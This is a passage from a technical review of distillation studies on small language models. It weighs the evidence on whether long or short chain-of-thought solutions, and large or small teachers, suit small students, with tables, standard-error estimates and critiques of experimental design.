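The rest of the gap is more solid. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and the two copies scored 56.2% and 61.0% on it. Treating the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

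$$\sqrt{\frac{0.562 \times 0.438 + 0.610 \times 0.390}{5000}} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one percentage point. The observed difference is nearly five times that, so an unlucky selection of test problems cannot explain it.

A difference of two AIME problems matters more at 7B, where the copy trained on long CoT solved four and the other copy solved two. That difference accounts for 1.3 points of the long-CoT copy's 1.7-point lead, so a tie on AIME would have cut the lead to 0.4 points. The 7B result is therefore close to a draw, and it is weak evidence of exactly where long CoT starts to win.

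The standard error above also leaves out the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues report one score per student and test, and don't report the spread between repeated runs. In the granularity experiment, repeated runs on GSM8K had standard deviations of up to 1.6 points. Variation of that size could easily reverse the result for Qwen 7B or Llama 3B, but is unlikely to reverse the result for Qwen 1.5B.

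One of the Llama results also looks odd. After training on short CoT, the 8B model scored 44.6% on MATH, below the 3B model's 50.9%. The two models belong to slightly different releases, but the larger one would normally score higher. If the 8B model's training on short CoT went badly, its gain from long CoT is partly an artefact of that low score.

### The largest gain

Qwen2.5 32B gained 13.7 points from long CoT over short CoT, far more than any other student. Almost all of the gain came from hard problems. With long CoT it solved 12 AIME problems and 34 AMC problems, compared with 3 and 25 with short CoT. On OlympiadBench it gained 13.2 points. On GSM8K, where it already scored 94.3% with short CoT, it gained only 0.6 points.

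However, this student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also wrote the short solutions. Training it on short CoT meant training it on its own correct answers, which could hardly teach it new mathematics. QwQ's solutions gave it a way of working that it did not already use. Part of the 13.7 points therefore probably reflects the difference between learning from a stronger reasoner and learning from itself.

Li and colleagues also trained the two largest students differently. They updated all the parameters of the smaller models, but for the 32B and 70B models they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They used the same method for both copies of each student, so the gap between the two copies is a fair comparison. The growth of that gap with size is harder to interpret, because the training method changed as well.

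Size also doesn't explain why Llama 70B gains only 3.8 points when a Qwen model less than half as large gains 13.7. Model family may be part of the reason. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama students on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and found that the Qwen students learned much more from them. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5 14B rose from 80% to 85.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 68.0% to 65.3%. The Llama model also averaged 12,697 tokens per answer, compared with 3,703 for the Qwen model.

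So a 70-billion-parameter student can learn less from long reasoning than a student one-fifth its size. Luo and colleagues found that solutions from DeepSeek's R1 transferred better than QwQ's. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.3% on MATH-500 after training on R1's solutions and 47.9% after training on QwQ's. They did not train on short CoT, so their results concern the match between teacher and student and can't be used to calculate a long CoT gap.

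The choice of long teacher also seems to matter in Li and colleagues' own data. They trained their two 3B students on long solutions from a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Qwen 3B averaged 33.5, which is 6.8 points below its score with QwQ and nearly 10 below its score with short CoT. Llama 3B averaged 33.3, slightly better than with either QwQ or short CoT. For Qwen 3B, switching between the two long teachers changed the score more than switching from QwQ's long solutions to short ones.

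### The comparison repeated in 2026

Lan and colleagues compared long and short CoT for Qwen2.5 students of three sizes. On MATH-500, the 1.5B and 3B students scored higher with short CoT, and the 7B student scored slightly higher with long CoT. Li and colleagues found the same ordering with the same students and very similar teachers. Both studies used 7,500 problems from MATH, but Lan and colleagues used the final QwQ-32B instead of the preview version.

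The reported results for the two 3B students cover seven tests. Minerva has quantitative problems in mathematics and science, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Test | Qwen2.5 3B, long | Qwen2.5 3B, short | Llama 3.2 3B, long | Llama 3.2 3B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
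| GPQA-Diamond | 19.3 | 25.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 45.3 | 51.4 |
| Minerva | 20.1 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.1 | 27.0 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Average | 32.3 | 37.8 | 27.7 | 30.7 |

Short CoT does better in every one of the 14 comparisons except Llama on GSM8K, the easiest test. On the five tests that both studies used, the long CoT gap is −5.3 for Qwen and −3.1 for Llama, compared with −3.1 and −0.6 in the earlier study.

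Lan and colleagues' scores are steadier than Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the student always writes its most probable next token, so each problem gets one attempt. Lan and colleagues sampled answers at random from the student's probabilities and repeated each test, 16 times for AIME and AMC and four times for the others, which removes much of the luck from the small tests. The repeated answers come from the same trained student, so they don't show how much retraining the students would change the scores.

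### Answers that never finish

A student trained on long CoT writes much longer answers, so it can reach the length limit before giving a result, and the answer then counts as wrong. Li and colleagues set the limit at about 16,000 tokens. They show one small student trained on long CoT that repeats its reasoning and fails to stop. Greedy decoding may encourage this, because a model that always chooses the most probable token has no random variation to break the loop.

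The 16,000-token limit probably accounts for only part of their gap. After training on long CoT, Qwen 3B wrote 3,385 tokens per answer on average, so at most about 21% of its answers could have reached the limit. The true share must have been lower, because that figure assumes every other answer was empty. Still, a few per cent of unfinished answers would be enough to produce much of a three-point gap.

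Lan and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens and found larger gaps. This is consistent with the limit penalising long answers, but they also used a different version of QwQ and trained for three passes instead of two, which could also explain the larger gaps.

The best evidence comes from *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which trained three students of about a billion parameters or fewer (Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B). The teachers were three pairs of Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each pair had a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Every student-teacher combination was trained three times using LoRA. Both teachers in a pair attempted the same MATH problems, and the students trained only on the problems both had solved.

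Averaged over the nine combinations of student and teacher pair, short solutions gave much better results:

| Measure | Trained on long CoT | Trained on short CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 200 MATH-500 problems | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| Tokens per MATH-500 answer | 4,820 | 1,218 |
| Score on 200 GSM8K problems | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Tokens per GSM8K answer | 3,596 | 411 |

The students trained on long CoT finished only 37% of their MATH-500 answers, while those trained on short CoT finished about 89%. Most of the improvement from short CoT came from students finishing more answers. Among finished answers alone, the students trained on long CoT did better in eight of the nine combinations. Dividing the scores by the shares of finished answers suggests that roughly 38% of finished answers were correct after long CoT and 27% after short CoT.

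This doesn't prove that the students learned to reason better from long CoT because, as Kim and colleagues note, the problems the students finished were easier. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare the students only on problems that both finished.

Kim and colleagues allowed most students 7,680 tokens, but OLMo only 3,840 because it cannot handle longer texts. This limit is clearly a problem for OLMo, and some of its long training solutions did not fit either. But between 14% and 80% of the answers after long CoT were loops, depending on the combination, and a higher limit does not help a student that repeats itself. Greedy decoding did not cause the loops, because these students sampled their answers.

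Failing to finish is a real weakness, because even good reasoning doesn't help a user who gets no answer. But it is different from being unable to follow complex reasoning. Li and colleagues say that small models "struggle to internalize the multi-step logic" of long solutions, whereas Kim and colleagues' results suggest that much of the smallest students' difficulty is in ending the text.

### Outside mathematics

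Li and colleagues tested only mathematics, which they list as a limitation. GPQA-Diamond covers science, but it is too hard for these students to be informative. Guessing among its four options would score 25%, and all the students Kim and colleagues tested scored less than that. In Lan and colleagues' study, Qwen 3B scored 25.9% after short CoT and 19.3% after long CoT. A score below chance suggests that many of the model's answers never named an option, so the drop probably isn't evidence about scientific reasoning.

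Kajitsuka and colleagues ran a broader test with BIG-Bench Hard. They selected 15 tasks on which the teachers scored far higher than the students, split each task's examples into training and test sets, and trained Qwen2.5 students on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then checked whether short CoT works better for the smallest students and whether its advantage shrinks or reverses as the students get larger. Only two of the ten tasks on which training reliably helped showed this pattern. One involves tracking seven objects that people keep swapping, and the other, Temporal Sequences, involves working out the order and timing of events.

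This suggests that the long CoT gap may be common in mathematics and uncommon elsewhere. But the experiment differs from the mathematics ones in other ways. The students practised on the same kind of task as the test, and each teacher contributed every solution it got right, so the two training sets could differ in size. The test sets were small, and most results come from a single run. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four representative tasks with three runs each, they found no advantage for the weaker teacher that held up across runs.

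### Large and small teachers

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Both wrote short CoT. The large-teacher gap is a student's score after learning from the large teacher minus its score after learning from the small one. The last column is again recalculated without AIME and AMC.

| Student | Score with large teacher | Score with small teacher | Large-teacher gap | Gap without AIME and AMC |
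|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 | +7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
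| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 | +1.3 |

For small students, the advantage of a small teacher over a large one is much weaker than the advantage of short CoT over long. Qwen 0.5B loses the most with the large teacher, 3.5 points, but 2.5 of those points come from AMC, where it solved two problems after learning from the large teacher and seven after learning from the small one. Without the two small tests, every student up to 3B does slightly better with the small teacher, by one to two points.

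Results with other teachers support the idea that the weakest students learn slightly less from larger teachers. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Gemma 2 (9B and 27B) and two of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). With all three pairs, including the original one, Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B did better with the smaller teacher, though five of these six differences were under two points. Students of 1.5B and 3B did better with the smaller teacher in some cases and with the larger one in others. Students of 7B and above never did worse on average with the larger teacher.

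The larger students' gains from the large teacher are less surprising because the 7B, 14B and 32B students in the main experiment were all bigger than their small teacher. A 7B student probably loses something by imitating a 3B model, and this could account for much of the 6.6-point gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that nobody who wants a cheap model would choose a teacher smaller than the student. With the small teacher, the 3B student was learning from its own solutions, and it did about as well as with a teacher 24 times its size.

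The word "simpler" also poorly describes the small teacher's reasoning in this experiment. To find the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, the large teacher writes $128 = 2^7$ in one step and factors the other two numbers the same way. The small teacher divides 128 by 2 seven times, writing out each result, and then works through the other two numbers. When rounding 7/9 to two decimal places, the small teacher explains the rounding rule, while the large one just gives 0.78.

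In these examples, the small teacher's solutions are more detailed. If that is typical, the weakest students learn slightly better from finer steps here, which is evidence against the idea that weak models need less detail. There are only a few examples, though, and a third one is mixed. In that one, the small teacher uses an easier method to solve an equation with a square root. It finds a substitution that leads to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, while the large teacher squares both sides and gets $16a^4 - 44a^2 + 24 = 0$.

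On BIG-Bench Hard, small students benefited from a smaller teacher more often than from short CoT. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared a 14B teacher with a 72B teacher. On eight of the eleven tasks where training helped, the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students, and its advantage shrank or reversed as student size increased. They argue that noise would tend to hide this pattern rather than create it. But if the two teachers were equally good, the smaller one would still win at the smallest student size about half the time, and a lucky win would often shrink at the next size. Eight of eleven tasks is therefore only modest evidence, especially from single runs.

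### Teachers from different sources

Chen and colleagues compared solutions from GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Gemini-1.5-Flash with the human-written solutions that come with most of the datasets. They report that a more accurate teacher did not always produce a better student, and that stronger students gained more from stronger teachers. On easier tasks, a less advanced teacher often did about as well as a more expensive one.

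They base the second claim partly on the correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's, which rises from 0.25 for BLOOM 3B to 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B. Like the correlations for granularity, these mainly reflect which datasets are hard. The prompts also gave every teacher the correct answer. Even a weak teacher could work toward it, so a more accurate one had less of an advantage than usual.

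Chen and colleagues found no clear tendency for students to learn better from a teacher in their own model family. This contrasts with Luo and colleagues' results for QwQ, but the two studies used different kinds of solutions. A student may easily imitate any model's direct solution to a word problem but have trouble imitating the long, idiosyncratic reasoning of a model from another family.

In mathematics, students generally did worse with solutions written by people than with those written by models, even though the human solutions were almost always correct. The examples suggest that this is because the human solutions explain so little. A typical SVAMP solution is a single line that divides 290 by 2 to get 145. A solution from AQuA-RAT, about a swimmer in a river, is a string of equations with almost no explanation, and one of them gives the upstream speed as $7.5 + x$ when it should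 be $7.5 - x$. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the more orderly steps in the models' solutions. This fits their granularity results on GSM8K, where every student did worst with the tersest solutions, so the disadvantage of human solutions may have little to do with who wrote them.

On StrategyQA the order reversed, and students that learned from human solutions did clearly better. Chen and colleagues suggest that people are better at conveying context and interpretation. The human solutions also supply specific facts. For example, the solution to the question about Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar gives the number of children each man had and includes the fact that geneticists can trace the DNA of one in 200 men today to Genghis Khan. A student that lacked those facts would gain little from a fuller explanation of the logic, so on this kind of question the content of a solution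 may matter more than its level of detail or the strength of its author.

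## Are the trained students better than they were before training?

The long CoT gap compares two trained students with each other. It leaves out the pre-distillation baseline, the student's score before it trains on any teacher's solutions. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues compared their students with that baseline, so Kajitsuka and colleagues added it. Using Li and colleagues' released code and training data, they trained six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and ran the five maths tests with the same prompt before and after training. In most configurations, the student scored lower after training than before.

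The GPT-3 and T5 students in the early studies gained a lot from the same kind of training, but they could hardly solve the problems beforehand, whereas Qwen2.5-Instruct already could. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that training on a few thousand new solutions overwrote part of what the student had already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

When they trained a 7B student with batches ten times larger, and so with a tenth as many parameter updates, it lost less of its score on MATH-500. This suggests that each update moves the student further from a well-tuned starting point. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the student forgets mathematics or merely adopts a style of reasoning that suits it less.

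*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar loss. A nine-billion-parameter chat model solved 69.5% of a set of maths problems before training. A copy trained once on a teacher's solutions solved 63.2%, and a copy trained on them repeatedly solved 64.9%. A further round of fine-tuning cut the original model's score to 27.3%, though it had never trained on the teacher's solutions. Fine-tuning can evidently damage a capable chat model whether or not a teacher's reasoning is too hard for it.

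The criticism applies less to Chen and colleagues' weakest students. BLOOM 3B scored much higher on GSM8K after training on written reasoning than after training on answers alone. The gap is so large that training on reasoning probably didn't lower the model's original score. For the newer Llama and Gemma models, the same comparison doesn't show whether training on reasoning improved them, because training on answers alone could have lowered their scores.

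### Comparing two losses

Suppose a student scores 50 before training, 47 after training on short CoT and 42 after training on long CoT. Its long CoT gap is −5. A second student starts at 30 and ends at the same two scores, so its gap is also −5. Short CoT is worth using for the second student, but the first would have done best with no training at all. The gap cannot tell these cases apart, because the baseline $P_0$ cancels out:

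$$\Delta_{Long} = (P_{Long} - P_0) - (P_{Short} - P_0) = P_{Long} - P_{Short}.$$

When both terms in brackets are negative, the comparison only shows which training did less harm. A method can then look good just because it changes the student less. Training for fewer steps would do this, and training on solutions close to what the student already writes might too.

The ranking that Li and colleagues found still holds for their students, but its interpretation changes. They wrote that small models struggle to learn from long CoT, which suggests that the models learn too little from it. A student that ends up below its baseline may instead have learned the new style well enough to disrupt its old one. Both explanations predict a negative gap for small students, so scores after training can't distinguish between them. It is also possible that about 5,000 solutions are enough to disrupt a small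 model but too few to teach it to use long CoT.

### What the filter removes

Kajitsuka and colleagues also object to Li and colleagues' rule of keeping only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. Of about 7,500 problems, the rule left 5,383 for the comparison of long and short CoT and 4,539 for the comparison of large and small teachers. The small teacher in the second comparison was a 3B model, so the rule excluded the 72B teacher's solutions to any problem the 3B model got wrong, which are the problems where one would most want a larger teacher.

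Someone training a model to use it would keep every correct solution from the chosen teacher. A stronger teacher would then supply more examples and cover harder problems, but the filter removes both advantages.

Li and colleagues had a good reason to filter. If one teacher supplies 7,000 solutions and another 5,000, a difference between their students could come from the amount of data. Showing that the reasoning itself matters requires training both students on the same problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues accept the filtered experiments as valid evidence that a capacity gap can exist. They ask whether the gap is large enough to outweigh the benefits a stronger teacher normally brings, and an experiment designed for one of these questions can easily mislead readers about the other.

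### A test on tasks where training helps

The revised test needed tasks that the students could still learn. Kajitsuka and colleagues reasoned that if a model improves when its prompt contains many worked examples, it should also improve from training on them. In earlier work, one of them had found that such prompts no longer helped strong recent models in mathematics but did help on BIG-Bench Hard.

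To narrow the choice further, they compared the teachers with the untrained students. Each model answered the questions after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on a task, the selection rule was

$$G = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{teachers}} A - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{students}} A > 30 \text{ points}.$$

The four students were the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The four teachers were the 14B, 32B and 72B versions and QwQ-32B-Preview. On the task of tracking seven objects that people keep swapping, the teachers averaged 95.2% and the students 31.4%, a difference of 63.8 points. On Web of Lies, which asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth, the students already averaged 84.9%, so the rule excluded it. Six of the fifteen tasks that passed are versions of two puzzles, Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled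 Objects, with three, five or seven objects, so the set is less varied than fifteen unrelated tasks would be.

Most tasks had 250 examples, 150 for training and 100 for testing. Each teacher contributed all the training examples it solved correctly. The small teacher was the 14B model and the large teacher was the 72B model, and every student was smaller than its teachers. The short and long teachers were the same as in mathematics.

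Training clearly helped on these tasks. The next table shows the average of the printed scores across all fifteen, weighting each task equally. The scores before training come from each task's full set of examples, while the other scores come from its test portion, so small differences between the before-training column and the others mean little.

| Student | Before training | Small teacher (14B) | Large teacher (72B) | Short CoT | Long CoT |
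|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Training matters far more here than the choice of teacher. The 1.5B student gains more than 30 points with any of the four teachers, and its scores differ by less than three points between teachers.

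Some trained students did worse than their baselines on individual tasks, which the averages don't show. This happened to at least one student on each of Formal Fallacies, Penguins in a Table, and Logical Deduction with five or seven objects. With the short and long teachers, it also happened on Logical Deduction with three objects. Kajitsuka and colleagues excluded these tasks, leaving eleven for the comparison of teacher sizes and ten for the comparison of short and long CoT.

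### Teacher size matters for the smallest student

Eight of the eleven tasks showed the capacity-gap pattern for teacher size, in which the smallest students do better with the weaker teacher, but this advantage shrinks or reverses for larger students. Many of the eight are weak cases. The small teacher's advantage for the 0.5B student exceeds ten points on only three of them: 26 points on Tracking Shuffled Objects with three objects, 16 on Temporal Sequences, and 15 on a task about errors in translations from German. The smallest advantage is 2 points, on Logical Deduction with three objects. With 100 test questions, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so an advantage of 2 or 3 points is almost no evidence that the small teacher is better.

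The average over all fifteen tasks is steadier, and it also fits the capacity gap. The 0.5B student scores 4.4 points higher with the 14B teacher than with the 72B one, while the three larger students score about two points higher with the 72B teacher. The 4.4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of test questions alone, and variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. But the 0.5B student also did better with the 14B teacher, by 4.3 points, in separate training runs on filtered data, so the result probably isn't an accident of one run. Neither teacher was consistently better for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B students on the filtered data.

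This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, only the smallest students did worse with the larger teacher in every pair of teachers. The same pattern now appears on tasks where the student improves with either teacher, so the teachers can't differ only in how much they harm the student.

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated their runs on four tasks and found no consistent capacity-gap pattern. They chose these tasks to check interpretations that contradicted earlier work. Training had not reliably helped on two of them, and the other two, Date Understanding and Dyck Languages, had shown no capacity gap in the first runs. They did not repeat the runs on any of the eight tasks that fit the pattern. The repeated runs support the finding that some tasks have no capacity gap, but they provide little evidence about whether the gap is real on the other eight.

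The pattern was rarer with teachers from another family. Gemma 2 teachers with 9 and 27 billion parameters outscored the students by more than 30 points on only five tasks, and training helped on all five. Temporal Sequences was the only task on which the smaller students did better with the smaller teacher.

### Long reasoning that is not very long

Only two of the ten tasks fit the capacity-gap pattern for short and long CoT. Averaged over all fifteen tasks, long CoT was slightly better at every student size, and its lead was largest for the 0.5B student, at 2.1 points. This is the opposite of the maths result, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

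The test for the pattern involves some judgement. The 0.5B student's two-point advantage with the small teacher on Logical Deduction counted as a capacity gap, but its two-point advantage with short CoT on Tracking Shuffled Objects with five objects did not. The second advantage is less regular, since it reverses at 1.5B and returns at 3B. A stricter test would have removed some of the eight cases for teacher size, so the difference between eight and two is probably smaller than it looks.

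A bigger difficulty is that the long CoT on BIG-Bench Hard was less than twice as long as the short CoT. Qwen 3B averaged 448 tokens with long CoT and 244 with short, and the 1.5B student averaged 339 and 284. After training on solutions to maths problems, by contrast, Qwen 3B wrote about six times as many tokens with long CoT as with short. The BIG-Bench Hard answers were a few paragraphs at most, which left little room for the extended checking and changes of approach that define long CoT in the maths studies.

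The students also seldom reached the 4,000-token limit on BIG-Bench Hard, whereas much of the smallest students' difficulty in mathematics was in finishing their answers. The BIG-Bench Hard results are therefore good evidence that a reasoning model such as QwQ can teach a small student to solve simple puzzles, but weak evidence about whether the student can cope with thousands of tokens of reasoning.

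Short CoT might still be preferable if the user wants to limit token use. To test this, Kajitsuka and colleagues cut off every answer after a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 512, short CoT led long CoT by 81.0% to 78.7% for the 7B student and was slightly ahead for the 1.5B and 3B students. For the 0.5B student, the weakest, long CoT was ahead at every limit, even at 128 tokens.

### How much of a strong teacher's lead comes from extra data?

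On most tasks, the two teachers being compared solved nearly the same number of training examples. The main exceptions were Word Sorting and Dyck Languages. On Dyck Languages, where the model has to supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence, the 14B teacher solved 49 examples and the 72B teacher solved 90. The 1.5B student scored 14% on this task after learning from the 14B teacher and 49% after learning from the 72B teacher.

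To test whether the extra examples caused this, Kajitsuka and colleagues restored the filter and retrained the students. The next table gives the average difference between the two teachers' students across the four student sizes, ignoring which group was ahead.

| Task and teachers | All correct solutions | Only problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages, small and large | 18.5 | 3.3 |
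| Dyck Languages, short and long | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Word Sorting, small and large | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Word Sorting, short and long | 11.5 | 4.8 |

Most of the difference disappears, and the team concludes that the stronger teacher's advantage comes largely from the quantity of its data, more than from the quality of its reasoning. They suggest, as a rough guide based on only these two tasks, that extra data becomes decisive when one teacher supplies about 1.3 times as many solutions as the other.

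However, the filter removes harder examples as well as equalising quantity. On Dyck Languages, it cuts the 72B teacher's data from 90 examples to 44, all of them solvable by the weaker teacher. Training students on 44 examples chosen at random from the 90 could have separated the two effects. If those students had matched the ones trained on filtered data, quantity alone would explain the loss. If they had done much better, the harder examples would be the valuable ones.

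The filtered students also score so low on this task that there is less room for a difference. The 1.5B student trained by the 72B teacher falls from 49% to 12%, and the one trained by the 14B teacher falls from 14% to 12%.

Filtering lowered the average score over all fifteen tasks with every teacher. It removed 4.8% of the 14B teacher's data, and its students' average fell by 1.8 points. It removed 12.7% of the 72B teacher's data, and its students' average fell by 3.6 points. Li and colleagues' filter must therefore have lowered the large teacher's results more than the small one's. If all its correct solutions had been kept, the 72B teacher would probably have looked somewhat better in mathematics too, provided the students could gain from training at all.

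### Two tasks with opposite results

Kajitsuka and colleagues also tested three tasks just below the 30-point cutoff. On two of them, the teachers' average lead over the students was almost the same, 28.8 points for Multistep Arithmetic and 28.9 for Object Counting. Multistep Arithmetic involves calculating the value of a long expression, and Object Counting involves counting the items in a list of someone's possessions that belong to a category, such as fruit.

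| Task | Student | Before training | Short CoT | Long CoT | Long CoT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.5B | 27 | 62 | 83 | +21 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 1.5B | 67 | 84 | 93 | +9 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 3B | 90 | 94 | 98 | +4 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 7B | 95 | 96 | 82 | −14 |
| Object Counting | 0.5B | 48 | 43 | 26 | −17 |
| Object Counting | 1.5B | 56 | 51 | 44 | −7 |
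| Object Counting | 3B | 62 | 51 | 48 | −3 |
| Object Counting | 7B | 82 | 53 | 40 | −13 |

On Multistep Arithmetic, the weakest student gains 35 points from short CoT and 56 from long CoT. This contradicts the claim that weak students need simpler reasoning, and the difference between the two gains is more than three times its standard error. The advantage of long CoT over short shrinks as the students get larger, and the 7B student does worse after training on long CoT than before.

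On Object Counting, neither short nor long CoT improved the same 0.5B student, which scored 48% before training. Its score fell 5 points with short CoT, which is within chance for 100 questions, and 22 points with long CoT, which is more than chance would explain. The 7B student's fall from 82% to 40% is also more than chance would explain. Someone who saw only the 0.5B student's scores after training would count them as support for the claim and choose short CoT, because the student does much better with it than with long CoT.

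The task must contribute to this contrast, since neither teacher accuracy nor student size can explain it. The short and long teachers both solved about 90% of Object Counting problems and 97% to 98% of Multistep Arithmetic problems, and the same four students appear in both halves of the table. One plausible reason is that a 0.5B student needs written intermediate results for a long calculation, while a list of possessions is short enough that extra text mainly adds chances to lose count. Nobody has examined the students' errors to check this.

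These two tasks also show a weakness in the selection rule, which averages over students of very different ability. Before training, the 0.5B student was 67 points behind the teachers on Multistep Arithmetic, while the 7B student was only 3 points behind. The 0.5B student improved with all four teachers, and the 7B student got worse with three of them. The rule would have predicted this better if it had compared each student with the teachers separately, but it would still have failed on Object Counting, where the 0.5B student was 39 points behind and got worse with three of the four teachers.

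### Choosing a teacher

Kajitsuka and colleagues draw two guidelines from their results. The first is to check that training improves on the student's own baseline before comparing teachers or kinds of reasoning. Because a full check requires training the student, they suggest the 30-point rule as a quick first test. None of the five maths tests passes it, which is consistent with the losses on those tests, and scores did not improve reliably on any of the three tasks just below the cutoff. However, passing the rule does not guarantee improvement. Logical Deduction with seven objects passed with a difference of 48 points, but the 0.5B student ended at or below its score before training with all four teachers.

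The second guideline applies only if training helps and the candidate teachers differ substantially in performance. In that case, the researchers recommend the better-performing teacher for students of any size, which would spare developers a costly search through weaker teachers. If the teachers perform about equally well, developers can choose by cost or by the length of the student's answers. The researchers accept that the capacity gap appears on some tasks, but they argue that a much stronger teacher can outweigh it.

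The evidence for the second guideline comes mainly from Dyck Languages and Word Sorting, the two tasks where the better teacher had much more data. The Dyck Languages result is solid, since the 1.5B student averaged 49.7% over three runs with the 72B teacher and 13.0% with the 14B one. The Word Sorting result is less clear, because the 0.5B student scored 18% with the 14B teacher and 15% with the 72B one, and only the 7B student gained much from the larger teacher.

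A larger teacher can still be the worse choice. In *大きなモデルは小さなモデルの良い教師となり得るか?* ("Can a large model be a good teacher for a small model?"), Yamashita, Uchide and Saito trained students on arithmetic problems. Those taught by a 7B model scored 3.16 points higher on average than those taught by a 72B model. Students of large teachers consistently made more calculation errors, and the team suggests that differences in how the teachers laid out their reasoning may be responsible. A 7B model may already be nearly as accurate as a 72B one on arithmetic, so this result doesn't directly contradict the guideline. But developers should compare the teachers' accuracy on the task itself and not rely on their size.

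Both guidelines are based on small tests of Qwen2.5 students from 2024, mostly with one training run per student. The advice to check the baseline probably matters more for newer models, because a small model that already reasons well has less to gain from a teacher and more to lose. It will also be 30 points behind on fewer tasks.

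## Does more training data let small models use long reasoning?

Li and colleagues trained their students on about 5,400 long solutions, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 samples for its own small models. A student that does badly after a few thousand long solutions might do well after a few hundred thousand. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, tested this by training the same students on six different amounts of long CoT. (This is a different team from Luo, Song and colleagues, who compared QwQ and R1 as teachers.)

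The solutions came from DeepSeek's R1 and covered about 225,000 maths problems. The team kept one correct solution per problem, dropped the few longer than 16,384 tokens, and made training sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 solutions. The nine students were instruction-tuned models: five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama models from 1 to 8 billion, and Gemma 3 1B. A student's score is its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, with four or eight sampled answers per problem. The team also measured each student's score before distillation.

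### A fall and a recovery

Scores fell in all three model families and at every size after training on 8,000 solutions. Even Qwen2.5 14B fell from 50% to 45%, and Gemma 3 1B lost about three quarters of its score. Answers also became much longer, which Luo, Li and colleagues think gave errors more chances to accumulate.

With more data, the scores rose again and the answers got shorter. The 14B student was well above its baseline after 16,000 solutions and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5B student needed 32,000 to get slightly above its baseline. The two weakest students in the Qwen and Gemma families still scored below their baselines after 220,000 solutions. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before training, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%, compared with 24%.

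So a student's size affects how much data it needs as well as which data suits it, and a comparison at a single data size can confuse the two effects. Long CoT would have appeared to harm the 14B student if it had been tested only at 8,000 solutions, and to help it if it had been tested only at 16,000. Li and colleagues used a training set smaller than the smallest one here, so they probably compared their students near the point where performance is lowest. Some of the difference they found between small and large students may come from how quickly each recovers with more data.

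This doesn't overturn their result, because Luo, Li and colleagues didn't train any students on short CoT. A 1.5B student that regains its baseline with 32,000 long solutions might do even better with 32,000 short ones. For the two students that never recovered, even 220,000 long solutions were not enough.

### More examples or more training?

The larger training sets also changed how the students trained. The number of times training adjusts a student's parameters is

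$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{solutions} \times \text{passes}}{\text{batch size}},$$

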